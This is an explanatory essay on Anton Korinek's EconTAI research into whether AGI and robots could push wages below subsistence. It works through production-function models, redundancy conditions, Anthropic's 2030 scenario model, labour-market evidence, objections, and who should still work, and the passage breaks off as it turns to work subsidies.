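# EconTAI research on labour displacement and the future of work under AGI

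## The research programme and its central claim about human labour

The Economics of Transformative AI initiative (EconTAI) is a research centre at the University of Virginia. Its members study how very capable AI would change economic growth, work and the distribution of income. Much of their work is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform all the cognitive tasks that humans can. Together with good enough robots, AGI could in principle do any job people now do. The economist Anton Korinek, who founded the initiative, has argued with various co-authors since 2017 that wages in such an economy could fall below what a person needs to live on, even as total output rose sharply.

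Korinek worked on financial crises until 2015 and then turned to AI (Cole 2026, *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*). He launched EconTAI in August 2025 (Sablik 2025, interview, *Anton Korinek*), and two other Virginia economists, Basil Halperin and Lee Lockwood, joined him. The University of Virginia's *UVA Economics Professor Named to TIME's List of Most Influential People* describes EconTAI as the first research centre of its kind. A February 2025 grant notice from the Future of Life Institute, *University of Virginia*, lists $109,564 for this line of research.

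Korinek also works for Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models. In March 2026 he took leave from the university to join the Anthropic Institute, a research arm of the company, as Campus Technology's *New Anthropic Institute to Study Risks and Economic Effects of Advanced AI* (2026) reported. By September 2026 he headed Anthropic's research on transformative AI while remaining faculty co-director of EconTAI, according to Cole. Anthropic published one of the papers listed below, the scenario model of September 2026, whose authors state that the views are their own. The two core papers, from 2017 and 2022, predate both EconTAI and his work for Anthropic.

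The main papers came out in the following order, with several of the dates from UVA Darden's faculty profile *Anton Korinek* and from Korinek's slides for a Bank of England keynote, *Transformative AI* (2026):

- December 2017: Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*. Joseph Stiglitz is a Nobel laureate in economics.
- August 2022: Korinek and Juelfs (2022), *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, which became a chapter of the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* in April 2024.
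- March 2024: *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, with Donghyun Suh.
- September 2024: Korinek (2024), *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*.
- August 2025: Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025), *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, which lists nine "Grand Challenges", income distribution and human well-being among them.
- Autumn 2025: *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, with Lee Lockwood.
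- 2025 and 2026: successive versions of *Steering Technological Progress*, with Stiglitz.
- May 2026: *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, written jointly with Halperin and two other co-authors, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden.
- September 2026: Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, the Anthropic paper.

The subject has moved closer to the mainstream of economics over that time. In July 2026 Korinek co-organised a public statement, *We Must Act Now*, initially signed by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates (Buie-Moltz, 2026, *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*). The signatories hold that AI could bring change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution in much less time, and they call for research and preparation. This is much weaker than the claim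 that human labour will lose its value, so their signatures lend little support to that claim.

### Three terms from economics

About 60 percent of income in the United States goes to workers as pay, and this fraction is called the labour share. Most of the rest goes to the owners of capital and land. Korinek and colleagues use the 60 percent figure in their 2026 model, but in conversation with Sablik, Korinek put the labour share at roughly two-thirds.

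The marginal product of labour is the extra output from one more unit of work. Suppose a bakery with four bakers hires a fifth and earns an extra $200 a day after paying for flour. The fifth baker's marginal product is $200 a day. In a competitive market the wage settles near that amount, because a bakery that paid more would lose money on the hire and a rival could outbid one that paid much less. Pay therefore depends on what one more worker adds rather than on how badly the bakery needs bakers in general, and much of the argument about redundancy depends on this distinction.

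Labour-saving progress is technical change that reduces the demand for labour at given wages and prices, a usage that dates to the economist John Hicks in 1932. Korinek and Juelfs distinguish it from two milder possibilities. In an invented example, output doubles from $100 to $200 and wages start at $60. Under neutral progress, wages also double, to $120, and the labour share stays at 60 percent. This roughly describes most of the period since the Industrial Revolution. If progress is merely biased against labour, wages might rise to $90, leaving workers better off but reducing their share to 45 percent. Korinek and Juelfs cite evidence that the labour share has fallen in most countries in recent decades. Under labour-saving progress, wages would fall in absolute terms, for example to $50, while output doubled.

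### Land, labour and machines as the bottleneck

Korinek explains why wages rose for two centuries, and why they might stop rising, by contrasting three economic ages. In each age, some input is scarce and limits production, while people can make more of the others. The scarce input earns the high reward. Korinek represents each age with a production function F, which turns inputs into output Y at a level of technology A.

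Before industrialisation, output was Y = A·F(T, L), where A is technology, T is land and L is labour. Land was fixed and technology nearly stagnant, but the population grew until one more person produced just enough to keep one person alive. Labour was then dispensable in the economic sense, and landlords held the valuable asset.

In the Industrial Revolution, capital (K), such as factories and machines, replaced land as the main input alongside labour (L). Output became Y = A·F(K, L), where A is technology. Firms could build capital without limit and technology kept improving, but the number of workers grew slowly, so labour became the bottleneck. Output in the advanced countries has risen about 20-fold since then, and wages rose too because every new machine still needed people to work with it.

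Korinek models production in the age of AGI as Y = A·F(K, L + M), where M stands for AI computing power and robots. Because M is added to human labour, L, an hour of machine labour counts exactly as an hour of human labour, and building a server farm adds to the supply of labour as population growth once did. Labour becomes reproducible, and people lose the scarcity that made them expensive. In a lecture, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek said that if a machine can do a worker's job, competition moves the wage towards the cost of the machine. Korinek and Stiglitz had already treated the machine as a perfect substitute for human labour in their 2017 paper, meaning that it can fully take a person's place in production.

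Korinek openly acknowledges that all of this is conditional. The 2024 paper assumes both that AGI arrives and that robots able to do any physical work follow soon after. The second assumption matters at least as much as the first. In the lecture, Korinek estimated that only 10 to 20 percent of the economy is purely cognitive. Without capable robots, human physical labour would remain the bottleneck in most of the rest, and the plus sign would apply to only part of the economy.

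### The three concerns

Korinek and Juelfs divide the worry about the end of work into three increasingly strong claims. They use a production function F(ℓ, m), where ℓ is the amount of human labour and m is the amount of machines and other inputs.

Korinek and Juelfs's first concern is labour-saving progress, which means new technology that leads firms to hire less labour at any given wage. Unless people respond by offering less work, the market wage has to fall. This has already happened to part of the workforce. Korinek and Juelfs cite work by David Autor on stagnant or falling real wages among less-educated Americans, and a finding by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that automation caused most of the declines. They worry that highly paid workers come next.

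**Concern 2: perfect substitutability.** Machines exist that can replace any type of labour. Formally, for every ℓ > 0 and every m there is some additional quantity of machines Δm such that

F(0, m + Δm) ≥ F(ℓ, m).

If a factory sent all its workers home and some number of extra machines, however large, could restore its output, the condition would hold for that factory. Concern 2 is the claim that it holds everywhere. The case for this claim rests on the premise that the brain is fundamentally a device for processing information, so enough computing power with the right software, sensors and moving parts could match it. The condition does not depend on cost. A machine that could do a cleaner's work for $50 million a year would satisfy it, even though no cleaner would lose a job as a result.

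**Concern 3: strong economic redundancy.** Machines can do any economically valuable task for less than it costs to keep the worker alive. Korinek and Juelfs measure machines in units that cost one dollar each to use, so that Δm is also a sum of money, and they write c₀ for the subsistence cost of one worker. The condition is then

F(ℓ, m) ≤ F(0, m + Δm), with Δm < c₀ℓ.

If ten workers need $1,000 each to survive, the machines that replace all ten must cost less than $10,000 to make their labour redundant. This is a much harder test than undercutting today's wages. A machine that does a $50,000 job for $20,000 would push the wage down towards $20,000. That is a heavy loss, but a person can live on that wage, so labour is not redundant. Wages fall below subsistence only when the machine costs less than a worker needs to survive. Jobs could still exist then, but people without other income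 could not survive on them.

Redundancy can also arrive in a weaker form, and here the machines do not have to be able to do everything. Korinek and Juelfs call it weak economic redundancy, or Concern 3′, and define it by the market wage alone:

F_ℓ(ℓ, m) < c₀,

where F_ℓ is the marginal product of labour. Their example is an economy in which somebody has to press the on-switch of the machines every morning. Without that person nothing runs, so labour is essential and Concern 2 is false. But one person is enough. A second adds next to nothing, and with millions of people available to press the switch, competition takes the wage down to what the last of them would add.

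The weak version seems to me the more important of the two conditions for redundancy, because it closes off an easy reply.

Wages will hold up only if there are enough jobs that only humans can do, or that customers want humans to do, for the number of people who want them. Korinek and Juelfs note that a more generous welfare system could lead some people to stop working, which would raise the marginal product of those who remain and might lift the wage back above c₀. In a competitive economy, strong redundancy implies weak redundancy. If $900 of machine time replaces a worker who needs $1,000 to live, no employer will pay that worker more than $900. Weak redundancy does not imply strong redundancy, as the on-switch example shows.

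The machines that push down wages would also push down prices, and c₀ with them, so the outcome depends on whether wages or c₀ falls faster. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek expects wages to fall faster, because food and other necessities take a lot of energy to produce and he sees many reasons for energy prices to fall more slowly than wages. This is a judgement about relative prices and does not follow from the definitions. It would be weaker if energy became very cheap.

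### How long redundancy would take

Suppose machines can already replace all human labour, but at an absurd price. Korinek and Juelfs give a formula for how long the price would take to reach subsistence. Let cₘ be the cost of replacing one unit of labour in its most expensive use, and let that cost halve every two years, in line with a broad version of Moore's Law, the long-run tendency of computing to get cheaper. After t years the cost is cₘ·2^(−t/2). Setting this equal to c₀ and solving for t gives

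t = 2·log₂(cₘ/c₀).

With cₘ at $1bn and c₀ at $1,000, the machine starts a million times too expensive. A million is about 2²⁰, so the cost has to halve 20 times, which takes about 40 years.

The estimate depends far more on how often the cost halves than on the starting price. If $1bn is ten times too low, the estimate grows by less than seven years, whereas one halving a year would cut the 40 years to 20 and one every four years would raise them to 80. Korinek later reported that algorithms have been getting about 2.5 times more efficient each year, on top of the gains in chips. Multiplied together, the two gains would cut the cost about 3.5-fold a year and close the same million-to-one gap in roughly 11 years. This rough calculation applies a trend from the training of AI models to the cost of doing work, so it shows how sensitive the formula is and should not be taken as a forecast.

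The formula assumes that the whole cost of replacing a person halves steadily for decades. Chips have kept up roughly that pace, but robots also need motors, metal and electricity, which Moore's Law doesn't make cheaper. The formula also counts time only from when Concern 2 becomes true, and it doesn't predict when that will be.

In 2022 Korinek and Juelfs wrote that AI was "clearly nowhere near" being able to do all human work, and GPT-3 was among their examples of the state of the art. That account is out of date, because by late 2026 AI models complete long pieces of cognitive work on their own. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, says the range of tasks they can finish unaided doubles about every four to seven months (quoted in Zhao Ying 2026, a Chinese-language report for Wallstreetcn). AI still lags behind in physical work, so Concern 2 is still unmet. Korinek told Cole that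 AI was not yet visible in the macroeconomic data, and Zhao's report put US unemployment at about 4.1 percent. Limited use is part of the reason. "If the AI can do amazing things but nobody uses it," Korinek told NPR in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), it will have no economic impact.

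## How replacing workers with machines changes wages, the labour share and jobs

Whether machines lower wages or only shrink the labour share depends largely on what else the economy can make more of, and Korinek and Stiglitz show why with a model that has only three inputs:

Y = F(K, H + M).

Machine labour M is a perfect substitute for human labour, here written H, as in Korinek's formula for the age of AGI, so both earn the same wage. K is traditional capital, such as buildings and tools. Korinek and Stiglitz assume constant returns to scale, so doubling every input doubles output.

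### What machine labour does to pay

They leave F general, but a common textbook form illustrates the result. Suppose Y = K^(1/3)·(H + M)^(2/3), starting with K = 1, H = 1 and M = 0. The wage equals the marginal product of labour, which is (2/3)·Y/(H + M). In the table, machine labour M first rises to 1, matching human labour H, and then the capital stock K doubles to 2.

| | No machines | M rises to 1 | K then doubles |
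|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.00 | 1.59 | 2.00 |
| Human wage | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Income of capital owners | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Income of machine owners | 0 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Human share of income | two-thirds | one-third | one-third |

Adding the machines doubles the amount of labour while capital stays the same, so the wage falls by a fifth. Output rises by 59 percent, but human workers get none of the increase.

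Korinek and Stiglitz prove that, for a small addition of machine labour, whatever existing labour loses goes to the owners of capital. With constant returns, payments to labour and capital exactly use up output, so (H + M)·F_L + K·F_K = F, where F_L and F_K are the marginal products of labour and capital. Differentiating both sides with respect to M and cancelling F_L leaves

(H + M)·F_LL + K·F_KL = 0.

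The first term is the fall in the pay of existing labour, and the second is the rise in the return on existing capital. In the example, capital owners gain 0.20 and humans lose 0.14. The other 0.06 comes from the machines, since each new one lowers the earnings of earlier ones.

Investors then have a reason to add capital, because each unit earns 0.53, up from 0.33. Once K has doubled, the wage is back at 0.67. The human share stays at one-third because machines still do half the work. If capital and machines kept growing in proportion, the human share would fall towards zero while the wage stayed the same. Korinek and Stiglitz think this "would not be too bad for workers", as long as workers care about their absolute income and not about how they compare with others.

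The recovery may be slow. Korinek and Stiglitz cite work by Andrew Berg and colleagues, who found that capital might need decades to catch up after a major labour-saving advance. But wages can rise for a while if firms build up capital before the machines they expect have arrived.

### Why land changes the answer

The wage recovers in the example only because K can double, and nobody can double the supply of land. Suppose output also depends on a fixed amount of land, set at 1:

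Y = K^0.3 · Land^0.1 · (H + M)^0.6.

If capital and total labour both grow tenfold, with machines supplying all the extra labour, output grows only about eightfold, so the wage falls from 0.60 to 0.48. After a hundredfold expansion, it is 0.38. Extra capital can't prevent this, because the fixed supply of land limits capital too. Rents rise in proportion to output. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that real wages fall and the gains go to the owners of the fixed factor, so taxes on such factors are an important part of their remedies.

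With these invented numbers, the fall in the wage is lasting but slow, and only a very large expansion cuts the wage by a third. Technology that raises output per acre would counteract the fall. But workers could be worse off even if production needed no land, because their homes still take up land. Korinek and Stiglitz describe a city where rich owners take the homes near the centre, and workers move to the edge and spend more time commuting.

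The 2017 model assumes from the start that machines can do everything. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh model the transition to that point by ranking human tasks by complexity and assuming that machines can do increasingly complex ones over time. If there is always enough work that is too complex for machines, wages can rise forever, but if human tasks have a maximum complexity, wages collapse once machines reach it. Wages can also fall earlier if automation outpaces capital accumulation.

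### Two routes to unemployment

The analysis so far assumes that everyone who wants a job at the going wage has one. Korinek and Stiglitz give two reasons why this might not hold.

Wages may not fall to the level at which employers would hire everybody. An employer may prefer to pay more than that because people who feel cheated put in less effort, and a pay cut looks especially unfair when the owners are visibly getting richer. The firm then employs fewer people, possibly permanently. Unemployment could also rise if a worker's marginal product drops below the cost of living. No firm could hire at a wage that low, because a person who cannot afford food cannot keep working. Without public support, displaced workers would then be unemployed rather than very poorly paid. Minimum wages could in theory also cause unemployment, though Korinek and Stiglitz point out that modest increases in the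 United States have eliminated hardly any jobs.

In the other route, jobs disappear faster than people find new ones. Korinek and Stiglitz give the Great Depression as a historical example, attributing it partly to rapid progress in farming. Fewer workers could grow all the food people wanted, so farm prices and incomes fell, and farmers bought less from the cities. Moving to a city and learning a factory trade cost money that farm workers could not borrow. In their account, recovery came when government spending during the Second World War moved people into industry and trained them. Economists dispute the causes of the Depression, so the example illustrates the mechanism rather than proving it.

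### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues quantify both routes in their September 2026 scenario model, which divides the economy's work into tasks. AI can fully replace a worker within a single task, but AI and workers are complements across tasks, so when AI makes some tasks cheaper, spending shifts towards the tasks that still need people.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the public guide to the model, illustrates this with a nurse's job. AI helps the nurse draft discharge instructions, which economists call augmentation. It may record patients' vital signs by itself, which is automation. It can't bathe a patient. It may also create new work, such as checking an AI-proposed care plan.

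In the model, only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) are exposed to AI. They employ 62 percent of US workers. The split is rough, since registered nurses count as cognitive workers even though the guide names nursing as a job that displaced coders might move into.

The three scenarios differ in how much AI can do, how widely firms use it, how much it raises productivity and how often it replaces a person. The wage and GDP figures below are for the start of 2030, relative to an economy that has no AI and grows at 2 percent a year.

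| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of that work with no human involved | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in all other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
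| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme case, workers' total pay is almost the same as it would have been without AI. They receive 45 percent of an economy that is 1.32 times as large, and 0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60, the share they started with. The average wage of people in work is 9.7 percent higher, but about 8 percent fewer people have work, and the two effects cancel. Almost all the extra output goes to the owners of capital, whose income is 81 percent higher. Cognitive occupations lose 31 percent of their total pay, and other occupations gain nearly the same amount.

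The faster wages adjust, the more pay falls and the less unemployment rises. Korinek and colleagues assume that the cognitive wage closes half the gap to its market-clearing level each year. If wages adjusted at once, cognitive pay in the extreme scenario would be 42 percent lower and only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If wages were very rigid, pay would be 3 percent higher and 24 percent would be unemployed. The results also depend on how easily displaced cognitive workers find jobs outside their field. Korinek and colleagues assume that in the extreme scenario these workers search for such jobs about a quarter as effectively as in normal times.

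The supply of capital has an even larger effect on the average wage. To a first approximation, with all changes in percent,

0.6 × (change in wages) + 0.4 × (change in the rental price of capital) ≈ 0.6 × m·d·a,

where m is the share of tasks AI affects, d is how widely firms use it on those tasks and a is the productivity gain each time. The right-hand side is the total gain available, and the left-hand side divides it between workers and capital owners. In the substantial scenario m·d·a is 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or 5.4 percent. If capital became no more expensive, wages would rise by that whole amount. In fact AI raises the demand for capital, its rental price goes up by 4.6 percent, and wages rise by only about 2 percent.

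In the 2026 model, the long run favours workers because firms build more capital until its price returns to normal, and the gain goes to wages. This result depends on the model having no land or other fixed factor and on AI never reaching the 38 percent of jobs outside the cognitive group. The 2017 model makes neither assumption. If machines can do every job, building more capital at best keeps the wage where it was, and a fixed factor lowers it.

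In the extreme scenario, the average wage could rise or fall even by 2030, depending on how available capital is. It is 30 percent higher if capital is freely available, 9.7 percent higher under the paper's main assumption and 9 percent lower if capital is scarce. Korinek and colleagues defend their middle value for capital availability by arguing that firms can finance computing power worldwide and build it in a year or two, but they did not measure that value. They also describe a bad case in which AI replaces many workers but saves little on each task. GDP is then 7.2 percent higher, and making up cognitive workers' lost income would use 84 percent of the gain.

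Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. The scenarios leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030. This omission makes the results look better for manual workers, since pay outside cognitive work rises 34 percent only because robots do not compete for those jobs. The scenarios also leave out the feedback in which people who lose their jobs spend less, which causes others to lose theirs. The outside economists who reviewed the model disagreed about whether it overstates or understates the effects. According to Anthropic, some doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all and some regarded the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

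### The labour market so far

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within years. *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (Oman Observer) presents his forecast alongside the doubts of many economists. Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that "we don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market" (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*).

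The clearest signs of harm are among people at the start of their careers. *'It's not going away'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and Nela Richardson of the payroll company ADP run a live dashboard to track the decline in entry-level work that they found in 2025. But Brynjolfsson told the Washington Post in August that "there is still no sign of economy-wide job destruction," as quoted in Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026). Korinek and colleagues note that evidence on starting wages in exposed occupations is mixed.

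Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* puts the US labour share at a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Statisticians measure the labour share in several ways that give different levels, so the gap between this figure and the model's 60 percent does not mean the share has fallen seven points. The share was also falling long before current AI.

Economic data have shown little disruption so far, but this is weak evidence against the larger scenarios because all three scenarios start from the same point and differ little before 2028. At that starting point, in mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI affected 14 percent of tasks and that workers used it in about a tenth of the cases where it applied, or 1.4 percent of all work. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two would show how fast AI's capabilities, use and productivity gains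 were growing.

In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives a reason to expect the slower paths. He argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, because whether organisations can use a system depends on much besides its capability. He still expects jobs to change radically. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* similarly suggests that AI may take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves.

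### Objections to redundancy

Surplus workers push wages down until hiring them is profitable, so automating a job need not leave one job fewer for good. Many past predictions of the end of work instead assumed that there is a fixed amount of work to do, which is known as the lump-of-labour fallacy. Korinek and Juelfs fully accept that this is a fallacy, but reply that their claim is about how much jobs pay, not how many there are.

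A better objection is that wages rose through two centuries of automation. Korinek and Juelfs cite research by David Autor of MIT and colleagues, who found that 63.5 percent of US employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940. Korinek and Juelfs reply that no law of physics or economics guarantees that the pattern will continue. Living standards had barely changed for most people before the Industrial Revolution, and anyone who expected that to continue would have been wrong.

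In June 2026, the Wall Street Journal interviewed Autor alongside Korinek and the economist Martha Gimbel. Autor said that replacing people is only one of the things new technology does: "Technology automates, it complements and it creates" (MIT News, *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?*, 2026). According to his research with Neil Thompson, when machines take over the routine parts of a job, the remaining work requires more expertise and pays better, but when they take over the expert parts, pay falls.

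Gimbel objects that the more pressing question is the coming shock and "how painful is it going to be", as she told the Oman Observer. This is a fair complaint about priorities, but it doesn't refute the long-run claim. Autor's argument addresses that claim more directly, and it depends on whether people can keep moving into new work before machines learn it. People always have so far, but past machines could not learn a new job. If AGI can learn new work as fast as people invent it, new job titles will not protect wages.

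Some economists appeal instead to comparative advantage, the principle that a country can gain from trade even if its partner is better at making everything. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or cook 100 meals in an hour, and a person can write one report or cook five meals. The person should cook, because an hour of human cooking saves three minutes of machine time, while an hour of writing saves only 36 seconds. But the cook's hour is worth only about as much as the machine time it saves, which is 50 cents if machine time costs $10 an hour. Korinek and Juelfs make the same point in general terms, arguing that trade theory takes the workers as given and does not address whether they can survive on their earnings. The argument from comparative advantage would be much stronger if machine time stayed scarce. At $2,000 an hour, the same cook would earn $100. The disagreement is therefore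 about whether firms can keep building machines cheaply, as the 2017 model assumes.

Korinek and Juelfs call it a fallacy that an economy without wages would have no customers, since people can also spend income from capital or government transfers, and firms can buy machines to make more machines. Such an economy could therefore exist, but there could still be a slump during the transition, a feedback that the 2026 model leaves out.

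The last objection is that people will always want some services from other people. Korinek and Juelfs call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. They think these jobs could keep wages above subsistence, but only under three conditions. First, customers must be able to tell a human from a machine, which might be hard if a robot priest makes small mistakes on purpose to pass as human. Second, customers must still prefer the human when the machine does the job better, a preference that is harder to defend when a human judge's biases send people to prison. Third, people must have enough income, from work and capital together, to pay for human services.

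If all three hold, a modest preference for human service could keep wages high. Suppose output grows tenfold and people spend a fifth of their income on work that only humans do. Pay for that work would then be twice today's total output, more than three times what all workers earn now. The average wage would more than triple, even though the labour share would fall from 60 to 20 percent. Wages would collapse only if the share of spending on human work shrank faster than the economy grew.

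## Who should still work, and what work gives people besides pay

If machines can do most work cheaply, it is no longer obvious that people should spend their lives working. Korinek and Juelfs first ask which division of work and income would leave people best off, and then which institutions could come close to it.

### One person's choice

Their simplest model has one person, who values consumption and free time. If ℓ is the fraction of her time that she works, her welfare is

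U = u(c − c₀) + v(1 − ℓ),

where c is her consumption and c₀ is the cost of subsistence. Only consumption above subsistence adds to her welfare, and below it she dies. Both u and v rise more and more slowly, so an extra dollar means less to her the more she already consumes, and the same goes for free time. She would produce w if she worked all the time, and she has non-labour income T from capital, land, machines or a benefit payment. Her consumption is therefore c = wℓ + T.

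If w + T is less than c₀, she perishes, because even working all the time would not keep her alive. If T alone covers subsistence and she produces little, she is best off not working. Otherwise she works, out of need while T is below c₀ and by choice once T is above it. For T above c₀, the line between working and not working is her reservation productivity:

w̄(T) = v′(1)/u′(T − c₀).

The numerator is the value she places on the leisure she gives up for the first bit of work, and the denominator is what an extra dollar is worth to her when she lives on T alone. As T rises, the extra dollar matters less, so she has to be more productive for work to be worth her time.

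Suppose u and v are both natural logarithms and c₀ is 10. Then v′(1) = 1 and u′(T − 10) = 1/(T − 10), which gives w̄ = T − 10. Anyone who works spends a fraction (w − T + 10)/(2w) of her time working. The table applies these formulas to two people.

| Non-labour income T | Reservation productivity | Person who could produce 40 | Person who could produce 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none: must work to live | works 62.5% of the time, consumes 25 | works 83% of the time, consumes 12.5 |
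| 30 | 20 | works 25% of the time, consumes 40 | does not work, consumes 30 |
| 60 | 50 | does not work, consumes 60 | does not work, consumes 60 |

When both people live only on wages, the less productive one works longer because she needs most of what she can earn to survive. When both have a non-wage income of 30, only she stops working. Someone who could produce only 8 would die if she relied on wages (first row), but would live without working if she had the income of 30 (second row).

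Automation may well lower w and raise T at the same time. In the model, the person who could produce 40 and has no other income consumes 25. If her wage fell to zero, an income of about 15.6 would leave her just as well off, because she would have all her time to herself.

Zero work is possible in the model only because even the first hour of work makes people worse off, before counting pay. Some standard models assume that it doesn't, so people always work a little, even for almost no pay. Korinek and Juelfs deliberately drop that assumption, which is reasonable if work is simply lost free time, as the model has treated it so far.

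### Many people and a utilitarian planner

To weigh one person's welfare against another's in a model with many people, Korinek and Juelfs imagine a utilitarian planner, who maximises the sum of everyone's welfare. The planner can use whatever the economy produces, F(Σwᵢℓᵢ, m), where wᵢ and ℓᵢ are the productivity and working time of person i and m stands for machines.

The planner gives everyone the same consumption. An extra dollar is worth more to whoever has less, so moving money from rich to poor raises the total until nobody has more than anyone else. Work, however, goes to the most productive. In the model everyone enjoys an hour off equally, but society loses less output when the less productive take it. They have what Korinek and Juelfs call a "comparative advantage in enjoying leisure". The planner assigns no work to anyone whose productivity is at or below

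w̄ = v′(1)/[u′(c̄ − c₀)·F_ℓ],

where c̄ is the common level of consumption and F_ℓ is the marginal product of labour. This threshold rises when the economy gets richer and also when labour adds less to output. Either change phases out work from the bottom up.

Suppose the two people from the table share an economy in which machines produce 30 per person and each person's work adds to that. The planner has the more productive person work a third of the time and gives each of them 36.7. The less productive person does not work, because the planner has her stop once machines produce 12.5 per person, compared with 50 for the more productive person.

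The less productive person ends up better off than the more productive one, since she has the same income and more free time. Korinek and Juelfs acknowledge this reversal of the usual order. It also gives people a reason to hide their ability. In a large population, anyone able to produce 40 would do better to pass for someone who can produce 15, so no government could simply carry out the plan, which requires knowing what each person could produce. Economists call an allocation that ignores these incentive and information problems a first best. Korinek and Juelfs describe theirs as "Panglossian" and use it as a benchmark.

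They also argue that the benchmark deserves to be taken seriously because the market would have produced the same allocation if people could have insured against technological change before anyone knew who would gain or lose from it. But that insurance would have had to exist since the beginning of time, so the argument supports the fairness of the goal more than its feasibility.

Korinek and Juelfs also defend the equal weights, by working out what weights would justify existing inequality. In the United States, people at the 90th percentile consume roughly four times as much as people at the 10th. If the value of an extra dollar falls with the square of consumption, as economists commonly assume, a dollar is worth 4² = 16 times as much to the poorer person. A planner who could move money freely would then leave the gap alone only if the richer person's welfare counted 16 times as much.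 The same calculation gives a weight of about 5,000 for average US households relative to people in extreme poverty in Central Africa.

The figure of 16 depends on how fast the value of an extra dollar is assumed to fall as consumption rises. With the logarithmic utility in the example above, it would be 4, and if the value of a dollar fell with the cube of consumption, it would be 64. The figure also assumes that redistribution costs nothing. A planner who cared equally about everyone would still accept some inequality if high taxes led productive people to work much less. Someone who thinks that people deserve what they produce will reject adding up welfare at all, whatever the weights.

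Ben Charoenwong, then at the National University of Singapore's business school, responded to the paper at a March 2023 webinar. In *Discussion of “Preparing for the (non-existent?) future of work”*, Charoenwong asked whether a utilitarian view was appropriate at all, and thought that several of the paper's prescriptions held "by power of assumption". For example, if machines are much better than people at everything, it follows almost immediately that subsidising low-paid work is wasteful. This criticism is correct, but the paper presents its conclusions as conditional on that premise.

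Charoenwong's objection to the treatment of T is more serious. The one-person model takes this non-labour income as given, although it depends on who owns the machines and how heavily governments tax them. If investors expect high taxes, they may build fewer machines, which would leave less income to share. The order in which people should stop working would still hold, but the date at which a society could afford to let them stop might change.

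### Work that people value for itself

People get more from a job than pay, and Korinek and Juelfs add these work amenities to the model as a third term:

U = u(c − c₀) + v(1 − ℓ) + x(a), with a = αℓ.

The number α measures how much identity, structure, company or meaning a person gets from each hour of work. It is negative for someone whose job is dangerous or degrading. The more a person values the work itself, the less productive she has to be for it to be worthwhile. If α is above α₀ = v′(1)/x′(0), the first hour of work is worth more to her than the leisure she gives up, so she should go on working even if she produces nothing.

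If x(a) is ln(1 + a), then α₀ is 1 and the reservation productivity in the earlier example becomes (1 − α)(T − 10). In that example, the threshold at T = 60 was 50, so the person who could produce 40 stopped working. With α at 0.5, the threshold drops to 25 and she goes back to work. With α at 2, she would work a quarter of the time for no pay.

The model keeps α fixed while productivity falls to zero, which is doubtful. Part of what people value in their work is that somebody needs it. A nurse may find nursing meaningful because patients depend on it, and might find it much less meaningful if a machine were available that could do everything better. For people like that, α would fall along with w and they would not keep working for its own sake, though a keen gardener would hardly be affected.

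Korinek and Juelfs also ask how much money would persuade a person to give up work. If the job offers nothing besides pay, the amount is always less than the wage, because the person gains free time. In the example, someone earning 25 would accept 15.6. People who love their work would want more than their wage, and for some no sum would be enough.

Korinek and Juelfs cite 2022 figures from the polling company Gallup to suggest that most workers belong to the first group. Nearly 85 percent of employees worldwide, and 65 percent in the United States, were not engaged in their work. Engagement has changed little since. Gallup's *Global Employee Engagement Falls to Lowest Level Since 2020* (2026) puts it at 20 percent in 2025, down from a peak of 23 percent in 2022, with most of the recent drop among managers.

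These figures support little of the argument. They measure how people feel about their current jobs, but a bored clerk may still depend on the office for company and a reason to get up. They also don't measure how much a worker would want in exchange for leaving.

### When a subsidy for work makes sense

So far each person can be left to decide how much to work, because she weighs her own pay, leisure and enjoyment. Korinek and Juelfs give two reasons why her decision might still be wrong. The first is externalities, which are the effects of her work on other people. Workplaces create friendships that no single worker creates alone, and widespread satisfying work may help keep a country politically stable. But commuters also slow each other down, and people who work hard for status lower the status of others. The second is internalities, which are effects on herself that she misjudges. A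 lonely person may turn down a job that would do her good, and a workaholic may overestimate how much his job adds to his happiness.

The best subsidy corrects for both:

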